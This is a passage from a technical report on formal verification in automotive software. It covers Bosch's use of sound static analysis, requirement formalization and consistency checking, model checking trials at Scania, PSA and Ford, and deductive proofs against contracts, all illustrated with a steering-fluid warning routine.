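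Coverage matters as much as the number of alarms. A whole-system run may skip code that nothing in the system calls, which is harmless for that system. But Astrée also stops following a path when it reaches an error that is certain to occur. The code beyond that point gets no alarms because Astrée has not analysed it yet. The team compared the alarms by hand and found that the module analysis had missed nothing relevant.

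Analyzing modules separately saved more time on the larger system. For the small cruise control, a typical module took 48 seconds and the whole system took 157. For the two-million-line control system, the whole-system run took more than three days at low precision, and the team gave up on a high-precision run after several weeks. The module-by-module analysis took 12 hours at high precision, so it could run overnight.

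Even after inferred contracts removed 28% of the alarms on that system, the module analysis produced more alarms than the whole-system run, mainly because it also covers code that the product never uses. The main benefit for the developers was getting results before the system was complete.

Another Bosch team used the framework on a library of about a million lines that several products share, and got between 10 and 100 alarms per module. About 10% of these alarms should lead to a code change, which the researchers call a remarkably high rate for industrial use.

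The 10% also includes code that isn't faulty in any current product. For example, the analyzer may raise an alarm about a library function that reads a table entry without checking that the entry exists, even if every program that now calls the function asks only for valid entries. Changing the function is still sensible, because a future program might ask for an invalid one.

Bosch seems to have had mixed results analysing complete systems. Todorov cites *Analyze This! Sound Static Analysis for Integration Verification of Large-Scale Automotive Software* (2019) as evidence that Bosch had analysed large integrated systems successfully, but the three-day run in the later study suggests that this didn't work equally well everywhere. In *Automatic Sound Static Analysis for Integration Verification of AUTOSAR Software* (2023), Kaestner, Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often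 had to split up or simplify projects built on AUTOSAR, the car industry's common software architecture, and describe the tasks to the analyser by hand. AbsInt's analyser, Astrée, now reads this information from the project's configuration files.

### The checkers most developers know

Many firms that say they use static analysis mean tools that do not prove the absence of run-time errors. *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications* (Kästner, 2025) distinguishes sound analysers from bug finders and coding-guideline checkers.

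The best-known guidelines are the MISRA rules, which restrict programmers to a safer subset of C. One rule requires braces around the body of every "if", so that a programmer who adds a line later doesn't accidentally put it outside the condition. A tool can enforce this rule, or spot the division by zero in `a/0`, just by reading the text. To rule out division by zero in `a/b`, it would have to know which values `b` can take.

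A bug finder may skip code that is hard to analyse, so a division may still fail even if the tool reports nothing.

The weaker tools can leave out doubtful warnings, so they waste less of a developer's time. They also complement sound analysis. Todorov recommends running one of them first and fixing what it finds, so that the sound analyser has less to report.

Bosch uses sound analysis alongside ordinary checkers, not as a replacement for them. Its licence from AbsInt includes a separate tool, RuleChecker, for MISRA and other guidelines. Later in 2018, Bosch also signed a group-wide agreement for tools from another firm, Axivion. Electronic Specifier's *Axivion signs global framework agreement with automotive supplier* reports that some Bosch divisions had used Axivion's tools for about ten years, and that the tools' uses include MISRA checks.

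Even a firm that uses abstract interpretation may not be proving anything. *Application of Abstract Interpretation to the Automotive Electronic Control System* (2019) describes a tool that uses the technique to draw diagrams of how parts of a program depend on each other. The tool saved engineers many hours of reading code, but its purpose was to help them understand the software.

### Is it routine?

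Bosch uses sound static analysis in production. It has a company-wide licence and a built-in command for developers, and the analysis was in daily use five years later, which would be hard to explain if Bosch were only experimenting.

The evidence for routine use at several firms is weaker. AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis*, the product page for Astrée, names Bosch, the nuclear company Framatome, and Airbus, which has used the tool since 2003. Of these, only Bosch is a car supplier. Daimler and PSA published trials, but these don't make clear what the companies did afterwards. None of these cases comes from a robot maker.

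Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues write that car firms rarely use formal methods, but they rely on a 2014 survey, conducted before Bosch bought its licence. Large suppliers therefore probably use this kind of static analysis routinely, but public evidence firmly establishes this for only one.

ISO 26262 is not independent evidence of demand either. Its 2018 edition gave abstract interpretation its own row in the tables, and AbsInt's co-founder Daniel Kästner belongs to the standard's working group on software, according to the announcement of his 2023 keynote, *Abstract Interpretation in Industry*.

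A better explanation for the technique's survival is that it requires little work from its users. They don't have to write a specification. Cousot and colleagues consider this essential to Astrée's success, since formal specifications are often as large and as hard to maintain as the program itself. The analysis also works on old code and can run automatically every night. The vendor supplies the evidence needed to qualify the tool, and Bosch bought this evidence along with its licence.

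Most of the published runs, though, ended with a list of alarms rather than a proof. The analysis alone establishes the absence of run-time errors only when that list is empty. Otherwise, the conclusion also depends on the engineers who judged the remaining alarms to be false. An engineer who dismisses an alarm with a comment may be wrong, or a later code change may invalidate the reason. The Bosch team therefore prefers to write the reason as a contract, which Astrée checks again on every run.

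### What an empty list leaves open

An empty list of warnings proves the absence of run-time errors only if the information given to the analysis is correct. If the interface description lists a sensor's maximum value as 32,000 and the real sensor sometimes reports 40,000, the result doesn't cover how the program handles those higher readings.

Astrée analyses C source code, so its results hold for the compiled program only if the compiler is correct. For this reason, AbsInt sells CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Astrée does not prove limits on how long a task can take or how much memory its function calls can use. AbsInt has separate analysers for these.

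The biggest gap is that the analysis doesn't check whether the software does what it is meant to do. Suppose a programmer types 3000 instead of 300 throughout the steering-fluid routine. The counter stays between 0 and 3,000, which still fits in its variable, so Astrée reports no error, but the driver gets the warning after 30 seconds instead of three. To catch that mistake, someone has to write down that the limit is three seconds.

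## Formal requirements and consistency checks

A tool can't check an ordinary requirement like "Warn the driver when the fluid has been low for three seconds", partly because the sentence has more than one reading. Engineers first have to turn it into logic, which is usually the slow part. A solver can then look for contradictions between requirements before anyone writes code.

### From a sentence to a formula

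The engineer starts by naming the things that can change. Here, low(t) means that the sensor reports low fluid t seconds after the truck starts, and lamp(t) means that the warning lamp is on at that moment. The engineer also has to decide how quickly the lamp must react, which the sentence doesn't mention. Suppose the answer is one second. A colleague who doesn't want lamps flashing while the electronics wake up adds a second requirement, "never warn in the first five seconds after start". In logic, the two requirements are:

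```
R1: for every time t ≥ 3:
      if low(u) for every u from t−3 to t,
      then lamp(s) for some s from t to t+1

R2: for every time t < 5:
      not lamp(t)
```

R1 requires a warning only if the fluid is low for three seconds without a break. It doesn't forbid a warning after interrupted low readings, so engineers who want the lamp to stay off in that case need another requirement.

### How a solver finds the conflict

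A set of requirements is consistent if at least one possible history satisfies all of them. R1 and R2 are consistent because both are satisfied if the fluid is never low and the lamp never comes on.

But suppose the fluid is low from the moment the truck starts. After three seconds nothing has gone wrong yet, but R1 requires the lamp to come on at some time s between 3 and 4. R2 allows the lamp to be on at time s only if s is at least 5. No value of s satisfies both, so a solver finds the formulas unsatisfiable. Refilling the fluid after 3.5 seconds wouldn't help, because the three seconds have already passed.

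Researchers at Bosch and the University of Freiburg call a set of requirements real-time inconsistent if the system can reach a point where it has obeyed every requirement so far but cannot go on obeying them all. Their tools find such points automatically by turning each requirement into a small automaton with a clock, running all the automata together and searching for a state with no permitted next step.

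These conflicts are hard to find by testing. Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues explain in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* that if different parts of a program implement the two requirements, both parts write to the same variable, and its value depends on which runs last. The program behaves correctly in most situations and fails only when the inputs change at particular times.

The tools also check for vacuous requirements, whose conditions can never occur because of other requirements. Post and Hoenicke found one at Bosch (*Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, 2012). A car was supposed to recover energy when the driver pressed the brake and the accelerator was at 0. Another requirement put the accelerator's value "between 0 and 100", which the researchers had read as excluding 0. Under that reading, the car would never have had to recover energy. The engineers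 changed the wording to include both ends of the range.

According to *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024), ISO 26262 requires any requirements specification to be complete and consistent. The standard doesn't require anyone to prove consistency, and firms mostly rely on colleagues reading the documents. This is a weak way to find conflicts like the one above, because each requirement looks sensible on its own.

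### Patterns in restricted English

Few car engineers can read temporal logic, the family of notations for statements about time. A requirements document may also run to several hundred pages and pass between several companies, so training every reader isn't realistic. Restricted English is a compromise. Engineers choose a sentence pattern with fixed wording and fill in the gaps, and a program translates the result into logic. For example:

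*Globally, it is always the case that if [condition] holds, then [response] holds after at most [number] seconds.*

The steering-fluid warning needs a slightly different pattern, in which the condition must first hold for some minimum time. The published set that Bosch started from had no such pattern. Post and Hoenicke added one because control units often have to detect an error for some time before they store it.

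Most automotive requirements seem to fit existing patterns. In *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements*, Post, Menzel and Podelski tried to express 245 requirements from five Bosch projects in these patterns and failed with 39. Of these, 25 required that something be possible, such as starting the engine when the gear is in "park". Adding patterns for possibility reduced the failures to 14.

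The Bosch researchers had removed requirements that didn't describe behaviour. *Reassessing the Pattern-Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain* (Filipovikj, Nyberg and Rodriguez-Navas) examined 100 requirements from Scania without filtering them first. About 70% fitted a pattern. Another 24% described data, which engineers can often formalise in other ways, and the remaining 6% could not be formalised.

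A requirement can fit a pattern that is the wrong one for it. One of the Scania requirements was that the system should use the value "not set" if the parking-brake signal was faulty. The researchers could write this as "the value eventually becomes 'not set'" or as "the value is always 'not set' from then on". Both sound reasonable in English, but they allow different behaviour, and a solver will check whichever one it is given, even if it is the wrong one.

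Only the engineers knew some of the missing information. A low-fuel warning depended on the size of the tank, which the document said "is determined by" two parameters, without giving the formula. The engineer responsible had left it out as trivial. Researchers are trying to automate the translation from ordinary prose. For example, *Leveraging Natural Language Processing for a Consistency Checking Toolchain of Automotive Requirements* uses structured English as an intermediate step and the solver Z3 for the final check. Automation could save a lot of typing, but it can't recover formulas that engineers leave out of the document.

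### What the checks found at Bosch

Post and Hoenicke tested the method on 16 sets of requirements that Bosch engineers had already reviewed. Seven sets contained timing conflicts that the reviewers had missed. Three of those sets were among the smallest, with nine or ten requirements each. Repairing a set took up to ten rounds, because fixing one conflict often left or exposed another. In one set of ten requirements, the team deleted two, changed five and added seven.

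Formalising a requirement took two to three minutes on average, most of it spent working out what the original meant. At that rate, 5,000 requirements would take about 200 hours. The solver's time and memory use were less predictable. Some checks finished in seconds, one took an hour and a half, and checks on two sets of about 50 requirements each ran out of memory.

By 2019, Langenfeld and colleagues were running a faster tool alongside a Bosch development project. It took just over four hours to check the largest of their ten sets, which had 701 requirements. The tool reported about 310 problems in total. Bosch classed 100 of them as major, even though people had reviewed the requirements several times. The rest were still awaiting classification, and newer requirements had already replaced the requirements that caused them.

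The tool gets much of its speed from checking timed requirements in pairs, each pair together with all the untimed requirements. It can therefore miss a conflict that arises only among three or more timed requirements. It found no timing conflicts in the set of 701, which is encouraging but doesn't prove there are none.

This is strong evidence that the checks find real faults, but weaker evidence that Bosch has adopted them. The 2019 work was still a case study, and university researchers were developing the tool. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) says that Bosch uses requirement patterns to support verification during product development, citing two papers from 2012, one of them Post and Hoenicke's feasibility study. A systems engineer who took part in the 2023 survey said that even semi-formal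 patterns are "seldom used". Commercial tools exist, such as BTC Embedded Platform, which has its own pattern language, but in 2014 Filipovikj and colleagues described the tools on the market as not widely accepted. On the public record, this looks like a trial, perhaps with some production use at Bosch.

### Breaking down a safety goal at Scania

Requirements at different levels also have to fit together. If every part of the truck meets the requirements that engineers derived from a safety goal, the truck as a whole should meet that goal.

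A solver can check this by searching for an exception. Suppose the lamp must come on within four seconds of the fluid becoming low, provided the fluid stays low. The engineers allow half a second for the sensor, three seconds for the software and half a second for the lamp circuit. The solver searches for a case where all three parts meet their limits but the lamp comes on too late. It finds none, because the delays add up to at most four seconds. If someone later fits a sensor that can take one second, the solver finds a case with a delay of 4.5 seconds.

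Scania built a research tool that does this with Z3. The tool took signal names and ranges from the company's databases and could check whether two linked requirements ever applied to the same truck configuration. Nyberg and colleagues used it to break down a safety goal for the dual-circuit steering system, level by level, into requirements on a single software module.

The team found the work "truly difficult". High-level requirements that seemed simple were full of ambiguities. In their experience, formally stating what a piece of code does is very hard, stating what it is *for* is harder, and structuring requirements so that a tool can check the relations between them is hardest.

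Immediate feedback made the task manageable. The tool rechecked the requirements as the engineer typed, so when a check failed, the last edit was usually the cause. With overnight checks, the engineer would have had to search through a day's changes. The team thought a faster check might be worth having even if it missed more violations. This would mean giving up soundness, but a sound check is of little use if it is so slow that engineers stop waiting for the result.

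Nyberg and colleagues suspect that feedback also explains why Scania's code was of higher quality than its requirements. A programmer who makes a mistake often gets an error message within seconds, while someone who writes a vague requirement may never find out that it is vague.

### Using formal requirements for testing

Formal requirements can also drive tests. Scania tried this with a tool called LBTest, which needs no access to the source code. It works in a loop:

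1. The tool sends inputs to the system, records the outputs and builds a rough model of how the system behaves.
2. A model checker, which searches the states of a model, looks for a way for this model to break a requirement.
3. The tool tries the same inputs on the real system. If the system breaks the requirement too, the tool has found a fault. Otherwise the model was wrong, and the tool corrects it and continues.

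The team could formalise 21 of the 32 informal requirements for the steering software, though those 21 needed extensive rewriting. The other 11 either didn't relate inputs to outputs or referred to a particular test rig.

The researchers then deliberately put ten errors into the software. LBTest missed two and Scania's existing tests missed three. That difference is too small to show which method is better, but the two missed different kinds of error. LBTest missed changes to boundary values, comparable to a limit of 301 instead of 300 in the steering-fluid routine, while the existing tests missed changes to outputs. Using both would have caught all ten. One LBTest run took about seven hours, so trying many more errors was impractical.

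The share of requirements that a team can formalise depends partly on the notation. In *Post-Hoc Formal Verification of Automotive Software with Informal Requirements* (2024), Ung, Lidström and colleagues returned to Scania's steering module, again with 32 informal requirements, but used three notations instead of one. Eighteen requirements described what a single call of the software should do, three described sequences of calls and six involved real time. Only five could not be formalised, because they concerned behaviour outside the module.

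### Explaining the results to engineers

When a solver finds a conflict, it typically returns a counterexample, which may be a long list of variables and their values. Post and Hoenicke noticed that Bosch engineers quickly learned to write the patterns but had trouble reading these lists. They recommended that only specially trained requirements engineers run the checks.

Kaleeswaran and colleagues surveyed 41 Bosch engineers, mostly safety, systems and research engineers, all with at least some knowledge of formal methods. Of these, 44% found formal notation hard to understand and 34% found it easy. Finding inconsistent specifications was harder, and 73% called it at least slightly hard. Even among the 11 self-described experts, more found the notation hard than easy.

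Thirteen engineers then took part in an experiment. They first examined a simple airbag system with inconsistent requirements, using the raw output of a model checker, in which the researchers had highlighted the relevant formulas to make it easier to read. The engineers then watched a video about a new way of presenting counterexamples. Within 15 days they did a similar exercise on a more complicated system, the electronic power steering of a real Bosch product. This time they received an explanation in restricted English that identified the conflicting requirements and components and the step where the behaviour went wrong.

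| Engineers (out of 13) who... | Raw output | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| felt that they understood the result | 6 | 12 |
| identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| gave the correct reason for the conflict | 4 | 11 |
| proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

The last row is the most informative. The explanation named the inconsistent specifications, so the engineers could identify them partly by reading it, but they had to work out the fix themselves.

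The experiment had no control group, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. Everyone saw the raw output first, so they had already practised by the time they saw the explanations. They also knew that the researchers had invented the explanations, which may have made their opinions more favourable. But the study may also have understated the benefit, because the second system was harder and the highlighting had made the raw output easier to read. A second group that received raw output both times would have helped to separate these effects, but the researchers didn't expect to find enough suitable engineers at Bosch.

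Even with better explanations, only four engineers were positive about using the method in their own projects, while five were negative and four had no opinion. The main objection was that the method didn't fit their existing tools and processes.

### Whether formalising pays without a proof

Nyberg and colleagues argue that working more formally could benefit a company by forcing people to be more rigorous, even if the company never verifies any code. They would treat any later use of formal methods as a bonus.

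Trying to write a requirement precisely can reveal what it leaves out. The missing fuel-tank formula came to light this way, before any solver was involved. In another case, a Bosch engineer who rewrote a requirement about a voltage signal added the missing condition that the data bus had to be switched on.

But these are anecdotes, and none of the studies compared formalising with an equally long, careful review in plain English. The best evidence, the 100 major problems found at Bosch, comes from running a solver on the formal requirements. It shows that formalising requirements and then checking them can be worthwhile even if nobody proves anything about the code, but not that formalising alone is worth much.

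The amount of work also depends on the requirements a firm already has. Bosch's researchers chose requirements with explicit time limits, which tend to be concrete, and the documents had already been reviewed. Scania makes its developers responsible for understanding what customers need and puts less emphasis on documents, and one module in its trials had no written requirements. Nyberg and colleagues warn that stricter rules could make engineers less willing to write requirements.

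Keeping formal requirements up to date seems to take much less work than creating them. In the 2019 Bosch study, the team had to define about 5,000 signals and other quantities at the start, but could later formalise most changes within minutes. A firm that expects to maintain a product for years therefore has more reason to do the initial work than one that needs a single check before a deadline.

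## Model checking of controller designs

Engineers can still implement clear and consistent requirements wrongly. Model checking looks for such mistakes by checking every state a design can reach against the requirements. Carmakers have mostly tried it on Simulink diagrams and the C code generated from them.

### How the search works

A state consists of everything a system stores at one moment. Between calls, the steering-fluid routine stores the counter and whether the lamp is on. The counter has 301 possible values and the lamp has two, which makes 602 combinations. A counter of 300 with the lamp off and a counter of 0 with the lamp on never occur after a call, which leaves 600 reachable states. Each has two transitions to a next state, one for a low reading and one for a normal reading.

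A simple model checker starts with the counter at 0 and the lamp off, follows both transitions, and repeats this from every new state it finds. It checks the property in each state. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, it has proved that the property holds however long the truck runs. If it finds a violation, it reports the steps that led to it as a counterexample.

Suppose the property is "the lamp comes on only after 300 low readings in a row". The routine doesn't track how many readings in a row were low, so an engineer adds a second counter that does. This counter is called an observer because it monitors the routine without affecting it. The model checker then finds a violation after 302 calls: two low readings, one normal reading and 299 more low readings. The lamp comes on after only 299 low readings in a row. The engineer can replay this sequence and decide whether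 the routine or the requirement is wrong.

Now suppose the routine also reads the fluid pressure as a 32-bit number and stores it until the next call. The pressure has about 4.3 billion possible values, and any of them can occur with any of the 600 states, so there are about 2.6 trillion states. A tool that examined a million states per second would need about a month to check them all. With another stored 32-bit number, it would need about 350 million years. This growth is called state explosion.

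### Ways to postpone state explosion

**Symbolic model checking** uses formulas to describe whole sets of states. If the pressure has no effect on the lamp, one formula that leaves out the pressure covers all 4.3 billion values. Todorov traces the idea to 1987 and notes that it let engineers check much larger systems. It suits computer chips better than software, which has a less regular structure.

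**Bounded model checking** checks only whether a violation can occur within a fixed number of steps. The tool writes out one copy of the routine per step, in sequence, and a solver searches for inputs that break the property. This often finds faults quickly. But with 100 copies, the solver would miss the lamp's fault, because the shortest violation takes 302 calls.

**Inductive methods** can cover a run of any length. They prove that a property holds at the start and that, if it holds before a call, it holds afterwards. The proof succeeds immediately for "the counter never exceeds 300", because the routine caps the counter on every call.

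This method fails at first for "the lamp is never on before call 300", although the property is true. Let *n* be the number of calls so far. The solver has to check every state that satisfies the property, including one with *n* = 5, the counter at 299 and the lamp off. One more low reading turns the lamp on at call 6, so the proof fails. No real truck could reach that state, but the property doesn't rule it out.

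One remedy, called k-induction, is to assume that the property held throughout the previous *k* calls. Here *k* has to be 300, which makes the formula very long. A better remedy is to add the fact that the counter is never greater than *n*, which is true because *n* grows by one on every call and the counter by at most one. The counter then can't reach 300 before *n* does, and the proof needs only one step. The IC3 method searches for such facts automatically, using many small solver queries instead of one large one.

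### Scania compares two tools

Simulink Design Verifier checks the diagram engineers have already drawn. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (2019) describes how the tool translates the diagram and the property being checked into constraints for a solver. Uppaal, a model checker from academia, needs a separate model made of timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks.

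Nyberg and colleagues compared the two on software that estimates how much fuel a truck has left. They chose seven requirements, five of which involved time. Simulink Design Verifier checked five of the seven in 25 seconds or less each, and the other two took 238 seconds each. The whole set took about nine minutes, which is short enough for an overnight run, but the software was simple, so the team worried about larger systems.

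Uppaal was faster on the requirements that the engineers managed to check with it, and one proof took only 0.2 seconds. But they had to build the model by hand, with extra supervision, and this took much longer than they expected. Uppaal couldn't handle fractional numbers, so they had to scale these up to whole numbers. They also had trouble matching parts of the model to parts of the real software. They ran out of time before checking all seven requirements.

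The speeds aren't directly comparable, because Uppaal ran on a simplified, handmade model. A mistake in that model could also make a proof worthless, so someone would have to verify the translation or automate it.

The engineers found Simulink Design Verifier easier, mainly because they could draw the requirements with familiar Simulink blocks. They still needed to know something about how the tool worked to predict which designs it could handle.

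### PSA's trouble with timers

Todorov's trials at PSA used SCADE, a design tool similar to Simulink but with a precisely defined meaning for every diagram. SCADE's model checker, Design Verifier, lets engineers draw properties as observers built from the same blocks as the design.

In 2018, an engineer with only a short training course used SCADE to model a function that manages a car's level of automation. Checking the model showed that some safety requirements didn't state exactly when they applied, and that the design contained errors.

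The 2020 trial used the lighting module on which Astrée had raised three alarms. The team checked eleven safety properties and found two more bugs that testing had missed. Describing and analysing the properties took minutes. Todorov acknowledges that more thorough testing might have found the bugs too, but estimates that full test coverage of some models can take weeks or months.

Cruise control was harder. One requirement was that it switch off if the car slows sharply for two seconds while the brake-pedal sensor reports nothing, because the sensor may be broken. The software runs every 50 milliseconds, so two seconds is 40 steps. Todorov also tried a delay of two minutes, or 2,400 steps, and a weaker version of the requirement that covers only harder braking and so must be true whenever the original is.

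The table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove the requirement for the whole design, with a limit of two hours:

| Tool | Original, 2 s | Original, 2 min | Weaker, 2 s | Weaker, 2 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCADE Design Verifier | 9 | 11 | no result | no result |
| Kind 2 | 1,370 | no result | 374 | 155 |
| JKind | 51 | no result | 7,064 | no result |
| JKind with Todorov's changes | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.8 |

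An engineer would have struggled to predict these results. The commercial tool handled the longer delay but failed on the weaker requirement, which is logically easier. Kind 2, an open-source tool, proved the weaker requirement faster with the longer delay than with the shorter one.

Todorov couldn't look inside the commercial tool to see why it failed, so he translated the design into a language that the open-source tools could read. The proofs needed facts that relate two changing numbers, like "the counter is never greater than *n*" in the steering example. Todorov changed JKind to generate and test possible facts of this kind. To limit their number, it compares only quantities of the same physical type, such as one speed with another.

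Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, then supplied a design with a property that involved 6,000 steps, and Todorov proved the property in a few seconds with the modified tool. Collins engineers later reported that the tool proved properties of their internal designs that they had been unable to prove before. The method works when the timers in the property and the design advance at the same rate, which Todorov considers the most common case in industry.

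Formulas that multiply or divide changing quantities remained a problem. The commercial tool rejected some properties of a second cruise control for this reason. JKind took two days to check one property of that design, compared with seconds for a simpler version.

Model checking can also compare two versions of a design. An engineer connects both to the same inputs and uses the tool to prove that their outputs always match. This could suit a company like Scania, where most software changes are small, because nobody has to write a specification. But it works only for changes meant to preserve behaviour, and any fault in the old version will also be in the new one.

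All of this was trial use. The thesis shows that engineers without much training can use a model checker, but when a proof of a true property failed, a specialist had to find out why and modify a tool.

### What Ford learned from two controllers

Ford and RWTH Aachen University spent two years studying whether model checking could work on the C code that Ford generates from Simulink. They used a commercial tool from BTC Embedded Systems on two prototypes. One decides when to disconnect the engine from the wheels so the car can coast and save fuel, and the other controls the clutch that does this. Together the prototypes had about 7,000 lines of C and 112 written requirements.

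The researchers found that 35 of the requirements were ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. They spent more than 70% of the project analysing and formalising requirements, and expected that car engineers without experience of formal methods would need even longer.

The tool found 20 cases in which the code violated a requirement. Some were simple slips, such as "less than" in place of the required "at most". All 20 came from the Simulink diagrams, not from the code generator. Ford and the researchers resolved every problem they found.

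For 29 requirements, the tool could show only that no violation occurs within a limited number of steps. Another 24 remained undecided. Some of these used features that the tool didn't support, such as certain lookup tables, and four were too unclear or complicated to formalise.

The researchers also made the task easier in two ways. They shortened the time limits in the requirements to 50 milliseconds, or five steps, although the real limits went up to five seconds. PSA's experience suggests that the original limits could have been much harder to verify. They also fixed the calibration parameters, the settings that engineers adjust for each vehicle. When they allowed these settings to vary, the clutch software failed five requirements it had previously passed. A proof for one set of calibration values may therefore provide little assurance about a car with different values.

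For ten requirements, the tool produced only bounded results on the whole controller. After the researchers cut out the relevant part by hand, about 350 lines of code, the tool proved all ten without a limit on the number of steps.

Westhofen, Berger and Katoen (2020) summarise the project as feasible, with room for improvement. They then tried open-source model checkers on the code, and *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) reports that these covered at most 20% of the requirements. One of the tools, CBMC, reached 63% after the researchers added k-induction, while the commercial tool reached 80%. The open-source tools had done much better in the main annual software verification competition, so standard benchmarks were a poor guide to how well they would work on car software.

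In a follow-up paper, *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once*, Berger, Nellen and colleagues (2019) proposed that, to save effort, engineers formalise each requirement once and let software translate it for several tools.

### Dezyne builds the checker into the language

Dezyne, from the Dutch company Verum, is a programming language for control software and has a built-in model checker. Engineers divide a system into components and describe how each one may communicate with its neighbours. Dezyne checks the components and then generates C or C++ code from the same text, so engineers don't have to maintain a separate model.

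Many of the checks need no product-specific requirement. For example, Dezyne looks for deadlocks, in which components wait for each other forever, and for components that break the rules of their own interfaces. Engineers can add their own properties by marking situations as illegal. *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cruise control that must never hold the throttle open while the driver is using the pedals. Dezyne proves this in seconds, assuming that the parts written in other languages behave as their interfaces specify.

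Chiari and colleagues interviewed seven engineers at companies that use Dezyne. Dezyne's users include Philips, the chip-making equipment manufacturer ASML, and the laboratory equipment maker Thermo Fisher Scientific. The engineers reported less work finding faults and better code where software controls hardware directly. All seven thought formal methods helped bring products to market sooner. Most of the changes to their work came at the design stage.

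They also complained that Dezyne was hard to learn and that complicated algorithms were difficult to express in it. One engineer warned that a wrong model still gives wrong results.

Four of the seven said that Dezyne scaled well. They avoided state explosion mainly by splitting any component that was too large to verify. One engineer had always managed to get the pieces small enough to check within minutes. But splitting takes time, and the engineers still wanted researchers to make better scaling a priority.

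One of the study's authors works for Verum, and Verum's managers selected the interviewees, so engineers who had given up on Dezyne were unlikely to be included. The study is good evidence that several firms use model checking in their daily work, but weak evidence about how satisfied users are in general. By the definitions used here, Dezyne comes close to routine use, though in machine building rather than at carmakers.

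### Does model checking last only without a separate model?

Scania's experience with Uppaal suggests that needing a separate model is a serious obstacle. Engineers have to build the model, update it whenever the code changes and show that it still matches the software. Filipovikj, Mahmud and colleagues, including engineers from Volvo's truck business, automated some of this work by developing a way to generate Uppaal models from Simulink diagrams.

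Collins Aerospace also built a translator for Simulink and SCADE designs. Model checking helped the company find and fix 98 design errors in one cockpit application. But a translator needs maintenance too, and by 2020 Todorov believed Collins no longer supported this one. The company was still developing other model-checking tools.

Avoiding a separate model doesn't seem to be enough, though. Simulink Design Verifier works on the engineers' own diagrams, but its published uses at carmakers are mostly trials. *Applying Design Verification Tools in Automotive Software V&V* (Chakrapani Rao, Rajeev and Yeolekar, 2011) reports a trial of it and two similar tools and describes obstacles to using them in production. Researchers from Aachen and Ford later tried it on a parking-assistance prototype and found that a gap between what it offered and what industry needed hindered its use. *Formal Verification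 of Charging Control Software Using Simulink Design Verifier* (Andersson, 2020), a master's thesis, describes another trial, at Volvo Cars.

Dezyne has two further advantages. Its users get useful checks before they have formalised any requirements, a step that took most of the time at Ford. The language also has no fractional numbers and no built-in notion of time, so engineers can't write some of the software that is hardest to model-check. Carmakers can't easily accept the same restrictions, because many safety requirements include a time limit and some software, such as Scania's fuel display, has to calculate with fractional numbers.

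A separate model can still be worth the effort when a design is small and a fault would be expensive, as with Amazon's data-copying protocol. A protocol like that probably changes less often than the code that implements it, so the model stays useful for longer.

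## Proving code against contracts

Deductive verification is a way of proving that a function keeps the guarantees in its contract whenever its caller meets the contract's assumptions. A tool turns the contract and the code into logical formulas, which a solver tries to prove. The tool works directly on the program text, so nobody has to build a separate model, and it doesn't check the system's states one at a time.

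Proving code against contracts can establish that software does what its engineers want, unlike checking for run-time errors. But engineers have to write the contracts, and often many extra annotations to guide the tool. Scania has been trying the technique on C code for about a decade, and NVIDIA ships products that contain code verified this way.

### Working backwards from the goal

A contract for the steering-fluid routine could look like this:

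```
assumes:     0 ≤ counter ≤ 300
may change:  counter, warning
guarantees:
  G1: if the fluid is low, counter goes up by 1, but not above 300;
      otherwise it goes down by 1, but not below 0
  G2: if the fluid is low and counter was at least 299, warning is on
  G3: if the fluid is not low and counter was at most 1, warning is off
  G4: in all other cases, warning stays as it was
```

To check G2, the tool starts at the end of the routine with the goal "warning is on" and works backwards. For each line, it calculates the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition before the line that guarantees the goal after it. For an assignment, the tool replaces the variable in the goal with the assigned value. For an "if" statement, it covers both outcomes.

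Here is the calculation for a call in which the fluid is low. The conditions are in braces, and the tool produces them from bottom to top:

```
{ counter ≥ 299, or (counter ≥ 0 and warning is on) }
counter = counter + 1
{ counter ≥ 300, or (counter > 0 and warning is on) }
if counter > 300:    counter = 300
{ counter = 300, or (counter > 0 and warning is on) }
if counter < 0:      counter = 0
{ counter = 300, or (counter ≠ 0 and warning is on) }
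if counter == 300:   warning = on
{ counter ≠ 0, and warning is on }
if counter == 0:     warning = off
{ warning is on }
```

The last line of code switches the lamp off when the counter is 0, so for the lamp to be on at the end, it must already be on before that line and the counter must not be 0. The line above switches the lamp on when the counter is 300, so a counter of 300 before that line is enough. The routine begins by adding 1 to the counter, so a starting value of 299 is enough.

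The tool now has a proof obligation, a formula that must be true if the code meets the contract:

*If 0 ≤ counter ≤ 300, the fluid is low and counter ≥ 299, then counter ≥ 299, or (counter ≥ 0 and warning is on).*

The solver looks for values that make the first part true and the second part false. There are none, so G2 holds for every call that starts within the contract's assumption. The 32-bit pressure reading, which had too many possible values for a simple model checker to handle, would make no difference here because the pressure doesn't appear in the formula.

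The other guarantees and possible run-time errors also produce obligations. For example, the tool has to show that `counter + 1` fits in its variable, which follows from the assumption that the counter is at most 300.

The method also catches the mistake that abstract interpretation missed, where a programmer types 3000 instead of 300 throughout the routine. The calculation then ends with "counter ≥ 2999, or (counter ≥ 0 and warning is on)". If the counter is 299 and the lamp is off, the contract requires a warning and the code doesn't give one, so the proof fails. The proof would succeed if the programmer had also typed 3000 and 2999 in the contract.

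### Calls, loops and time

The caller must meet the routine's assumption. That is easy here because the counter starts at 0, G1 keeps it between 0 and 300 after every call, and no other function may change it.

Larger programs consist of functions that call each other. Amilon and colleagues give the example of a helper function that adds or subtracts 1 and keeps the result between two limits. If the steering-fluid routine called this helper, the tool would check the routine using the helper's contract instead of its code. This keeps each proof small and lets a programmer rewrite the helper without redoing the routine's proof, as long as the new version meets the same contract.

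But the helper's contract has to be strong enough. If it guarantees only that the result is between 0 and 300, the tool cannot prove G2, because a helper that turned 299 into 7 would also meet that contract. Engineers therefore have to write contracts for functions that no requirement mentions, and a proof can fail because one of these contracts leaves something out.

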